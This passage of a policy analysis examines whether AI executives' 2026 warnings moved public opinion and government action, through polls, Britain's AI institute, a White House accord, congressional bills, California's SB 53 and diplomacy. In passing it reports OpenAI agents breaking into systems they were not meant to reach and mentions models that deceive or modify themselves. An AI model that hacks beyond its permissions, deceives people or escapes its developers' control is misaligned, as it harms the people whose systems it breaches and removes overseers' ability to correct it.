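Distrust may even increase concern. A person who thinks reckless people run AI companies has more reason to fear what those companies build. The 86% who wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, may have wanted them because they didn't believe the companies would behave well on their own. Amodei also asked for outside evaluators in September, but this support doesn't prove that he persuaded anyone.

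Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, but people can distrust someone and still believe them when they seem to speak against their own interest. To find out whether this applies to AI executives, pollsters would have to ask people whether they believe the warnings and why they think executives give them.

Distrust also came before the events of 2026. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 27% of people trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Republicans' trust fell the most of any political group, from 41% to 35%, but they remained the most trusting.

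### Break-ins, jobs, data centres and daily use

Of the other possible causes of a change in opinion, the attacks by OpenAI's agents are the hardest to separate from the warnings. OpenAI disclosed the attacks in the second half of July, and the main warnings followed in September. Repeating an earlier poll question in the seven weeks between would have helped, but Annenberg finished its interviews just before the disclosure, and Quinnipiac ran its two polls in March and late September. Even a perfectly timed poll might not have been enough, because most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer hadn't heard of the attack. Many Americans may have first learned of it from the warning itself, when Amodei used it as his main evidence.

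People's specific fears give some indirect evidence. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger. This fits what OpenAI's agents did, but criminals also use AI for hacking. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Executives had warned mainly about loss of control in September, and the agents had just demonstrated it, but this result suggests that neither the warnings nor the agents' actions had made it the public's leading fear. Still, a third is a large share for an idea that major newspapers hardly mentioned before ChatGPT.

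Fear for jobs is a better explanation for the change that came before the summer. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. In Gallup's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. CBS News found that pessimism about AI was linked to pessimism about jobs but not closely tied to party. These polls don't prove that worry about jobs caused the wider pessimism, because a person who dislikes AI may expect the worst from it in every area. But only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

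Opposition to data centres grew faster than anything else. Between Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, the share opposing new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Evidently, people can turn against data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct kinds of hostility to AI. Quinnipiac's March poll gave opponents three reasons to choose from, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

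A leader's support seems to matter less to voters when their own electricity bills are at stake. Trump strongly supports data centres, but opposition to them among Republicans rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two rounds, about as fast as among Democrats. In October, 58% of Republicans told Ipsos that they opposed a data centre in their community, though 53% of MAGA Republicans supported building more of them nationally.

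Daily use of AI is an unlikely cause of the pessimism. In Annenberg's summer round, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Enthusiasts use AI more, so the difference doesn't prove that use makes people optimistic. But if using chatbots frightened people, heavy users should be the most pessimistic. Americans also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on others. In the ABC poll, 57% thought it was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally.

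People who say they know a lot about AI are more worried, however. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Reading about AI may therefore have a different effect from using it, in which case warnings in the news could affect opinion. But people who already worry about AI may also read more about it.

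### Concern without priority

Before the September warnings, very few voters who expected catastrophe treated it as a political priority. In *The Argument*'s poll of early summer, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction but didn't list AI, only about 2% did both. The other 4% who listed AI must have had different reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

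Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for most voters until it affects their lives, and opinion could then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

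The autumn polls do not show whether the break-ins were enough of a crisis. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People can call any number of goals very important, so these ratings don't show which one would decide a vote. To find out, a pollster would have to ask *The Argument*'s question again and see whether the 6% had grown.

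## Whether governments and legislatures acted on the concern

Hearings, government spending and laws are a different kind of evidence from polls, which record what people say about AI when asked. Legislators have little time and ministers have limited budgets, so these acts are fairly good evidence that officials thought a concern deserved attention, but much weaker evidence of why they thought so.

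| Step | What it takes | How officials can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in a speech | A few sentences | Stop mentioning it |
| Hearing | Committee time and witnesses | Hold no more |
| Office or budget | Money and staff | Rename, cut or close it |
| Binding law | A majority and usually a signature | Pass another law or win in court |

A more formal government step isn't always worth more, since a well-staffed office can achieve more than a law nobody enforces. The subject also matters. A hearing on chip exports is about AI, but it doesn't add to the standing of the fear that AI could escape human control.

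The best sign that a famous statement caused an act is that officials cited it and hadn't already planned to do the same thing.

### Britain's summit and its institute

British officials were considering AI catastrophe before the one-sentence statement of May 2023. A government white paper that March cited existential risk from AGI as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger. In April the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, both to make them safe and to build up British industry. On 24 May Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed.

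The statement came out six days later, signed by all three executives. Sunak said the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and on 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety. The taskforce was funded before the statement came out, so the statement can't explain that funding. It may well have helped bring about the summit, and Sunak quoted it the week before the delegates arrived. But three of its signers had already made their case to him in private, and he had his own reasons, including wanting to show that Britain could lead on something after leaving the European Union.

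Public warnings had a more direct effect on who ran the taskforce. In April the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI", and in June Sunak made him the taskforce's chair. Hogarth, who was known for worrying about advanced AI, could then hire researchers with public money.

At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and mentioned problems of control. The declaration doesn't mention extinction and sets no rules for companies. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, often before release, but can't compel a company to hand one over or keep it off the market.

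In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement came three days after JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The new name is poor evidence that officials had abandoned the concern, because that July the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The institute instead dropped its focus on bias, a present harm. Critics of extinction talk had predicted that present harms would lose attention in this way, and the Zurich experiments couldn't test that prediction because they studied individual readers. But extinction talk may not have caused the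 change here, because Britain was trying to please an American administration that had its own objections to work on bias.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 the government hadn't introduced a bill.

### Orders and an accord in Washington

The United States moved faster than Britain and then reversed itself. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

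In March 2026 Trump sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, and catastrophic risk is not on the list.

On 2 June, three months before he called AI catastrophe a hoax, Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models early. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as focused on cybersecurity. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised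 the result. The Democratic senator Mark Warner also praised it, adding that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

The order came before the executives' loudest warnings, so those warnings can't have caused it. A better explanation is that new models had become good enough at hacking to worry security officials. The officials didn't need to believe that AI could cause human extinction to want to examine these models.

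The executives more clearly influenced the accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. It must also have an internal team to check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee.

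The accord's outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and its language on hacking describes what OpenAI's agents did in July. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, which was the main point of Amodei's essay. Even Mark Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his position. It seems to include only those of the executives' proposals that no company objected to.

The accord is a weak constraint. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and agree on easy tests. At a later meeting with officials, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal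 standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord matters more as recognition of the concern. Two weeks after dismissing the danger as a hoax in his posts, the president signed a document that treats unintended behaviour by AI as something companies must guard against. He didn't retract the posts, so officials could cite either them or the accord.

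On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Associated Press (2026) adds in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* that Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. That gives people who worry about AI a way to raise their concerns, but a task force led by an intelligence chief may pay more attention to foreign espionage than to the risk of misaligned AI.

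The name of the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, set up on 13 October, reveals little about its work. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, lists six aims, including coordinating prosecutions, preventing misuse and advising on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". None mentions AI escaping control. The new body also takes over the work of a task force the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court, so it may try to strike down AI safety laws.

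### What Congress considered

In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". Later congressional sessions on AI often had other subjects. The House Science Committee's (2026) charter for a January hearing on Trump's AI Action Plan cites an earlier House report with 89 recommendations. The charter lists computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and evaluations of AI systems as examples of recommendations that matched the plan.

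By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Like the superintelligence statement, the conference featured names familiar to both parties.

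Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Sanders telling the conference that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Senator Chris Van Hollen said in a video the same day that the White House wasn't asleep but was honouring an "implicit deal" with technology investors who had backed Trump. If the White House has already agreed not to act, warnings won't change its policy, though they could if it were merely inattentive. Van Hollen's charge is hard to check because an implicit deal leaves no written record.

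A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Amodei says current models can already deceive, so this clause might cover products now on sale. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and violators could face 20 years in prison. By outside estimates, GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023.

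The executives' warnings gave Sanders a stronger argument for a halt he already wanted. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them carry on. He had already announced a bill in March to stop the construction of data centres, as Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes. The bill would also have given the public half of the largest AI companies.

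The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but rejected their proposed remedy and called for "a more measured approach".

### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about catastrophe. Local ballot measures were about data centres alone. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 that passed, while Landes gives about 33 out of 45 and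 says that voters were mainly worried about bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

Senators responded first to concern about electricity costs, which voters could see on their bills. On 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that includes protections for people whose electricity costs rise because of data centres. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee.

The other measure with a good chance of passing would limit chip exports to China. Members of both parties tried to attach it to the annual defence bill after reports that a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader both supported the idea. The limits might slow Chinese AI, but their backers wanted to protect an American lead, and the limits would do nothing about an American system that got out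 of control.

Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Amodei's September essay may have influenced the draft, though the companies' employees had raised the same issue in July. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate why AI systems malfunction but can't subpoena anyone.

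Committee rivalry is another obstacle. House Democrats considered a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

Trump can also veto whatever passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

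### State laws and the people who write them

California has gone furthest in writing loss of control into American law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

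Expert influence is easier to trace in California than in most of the federal record. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed that bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contains all three. As a well-known sceptic of the earlier bill, Li may have done more to help get SB 53 signed than another scientist alarmed about AI would have.

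Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff offer an explanation of why such laws sometimes pass with support from both parties. For *How new issues become polarized*, they surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party fight:

- how people define the problem
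- which policy tool they propose
- who speaks for it
- which established area of policy it becomes part of

Academics tended to keep the support of both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives could provoke opposition. That would make Altman a riskier witness than Geoffrey Hinton, regardless of what either said.

They also describe "subsystem shopping", in which a bill's backers attach AI to whichever existing policy area makes the bill easiest to pass. The 2026 Congress fits this pattern, since legislators put data centres into an energy bill and chips into a defence bill, areas where both parties were used to bargaining. Loss of control over AI has no comparable policy area, and proposing a new department to deal with it invites the usual argument about the size of government.

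Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part in the survey, and the case studies cover only measures that became law, leaving out bills that died in party disputes. The study also finds that cooperation weakened as lobbying became better organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

A survey of local US officials shows that views on AI regulation can change quickly before party positions are fixed. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

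The second round took place in May and June 2023, just as the one-sentence statement appeared and two months after the pause letter. ChatGPT had also come out since the first round, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other influences. Many of the effects these officials expected from AI were more familiar, such as increased surveillance, which 83% predicted. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Officials who feel uninformed may rely heavily on the experts or party leaders they trust.

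### Diplomacy

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member. An AI company executive had addressed the council before, when Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark spoke at its first meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States, which had told the council a year before the 2026 briefing that it rejected centralised control of AI, can veto any resolution imposing such duties.

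Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Representative Ro Khanna had asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would have gone further. The September warnings may have made talks more urgent, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI risk in May 2024, under Biden.

Bessent said on television that when Trump and Xi met again in China in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. The newer agreement covers far more decisions, but there is no written text to hold either government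 to. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or approves a thousand at once.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that limits are needed because commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's advice. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, long before most executives spoke about losing control of superintelligence. The understanding is therefore weak evidence that the executives persuaded anyone.

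### Symbols and first steps

In 1964 the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that governments often reassure a worried public with symbols while organised interests get the material benefits. Parts of the American record fit his argument. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo, but its programmes carried on as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The companies got a shorter review period in June and an accord without penalties in September. A voluntary accord can also delay a law, because opponents can say that companies are already doing what a bill would require.

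People who see nonbinding agreements as preparation for law can point to California. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made an unenforceable promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Sixteen months later, SB 53 required large developers to publish such frameworks, and companies that had already written one had less reason to call the requirement impossible to meet. The White House accord also leaves open the possibility of legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

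Voluntary measures prepare for law when they produce something legislators can use. Britain's institute has trained staff and tested methods, which it would keep under a new name and which could support a regulator. The accord may produce auditors with experience of frontier models, but it doesn't require them to publish their findings or use the same tests, so legislators could have six private arrangements that they can't compare. Official recognition of the concern doesn't always build over time. The reporting rules in Biden's order were compulsory, but they lasted less than 15 months.

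The companies' deadline for minimum internal standards is 31 January 2027, about four weeks after the new Congress begins. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing many bills for that month. The bills' sponsors could copy the companies' standards into law, and opponents could cite the same standards as proof that no law is needed.
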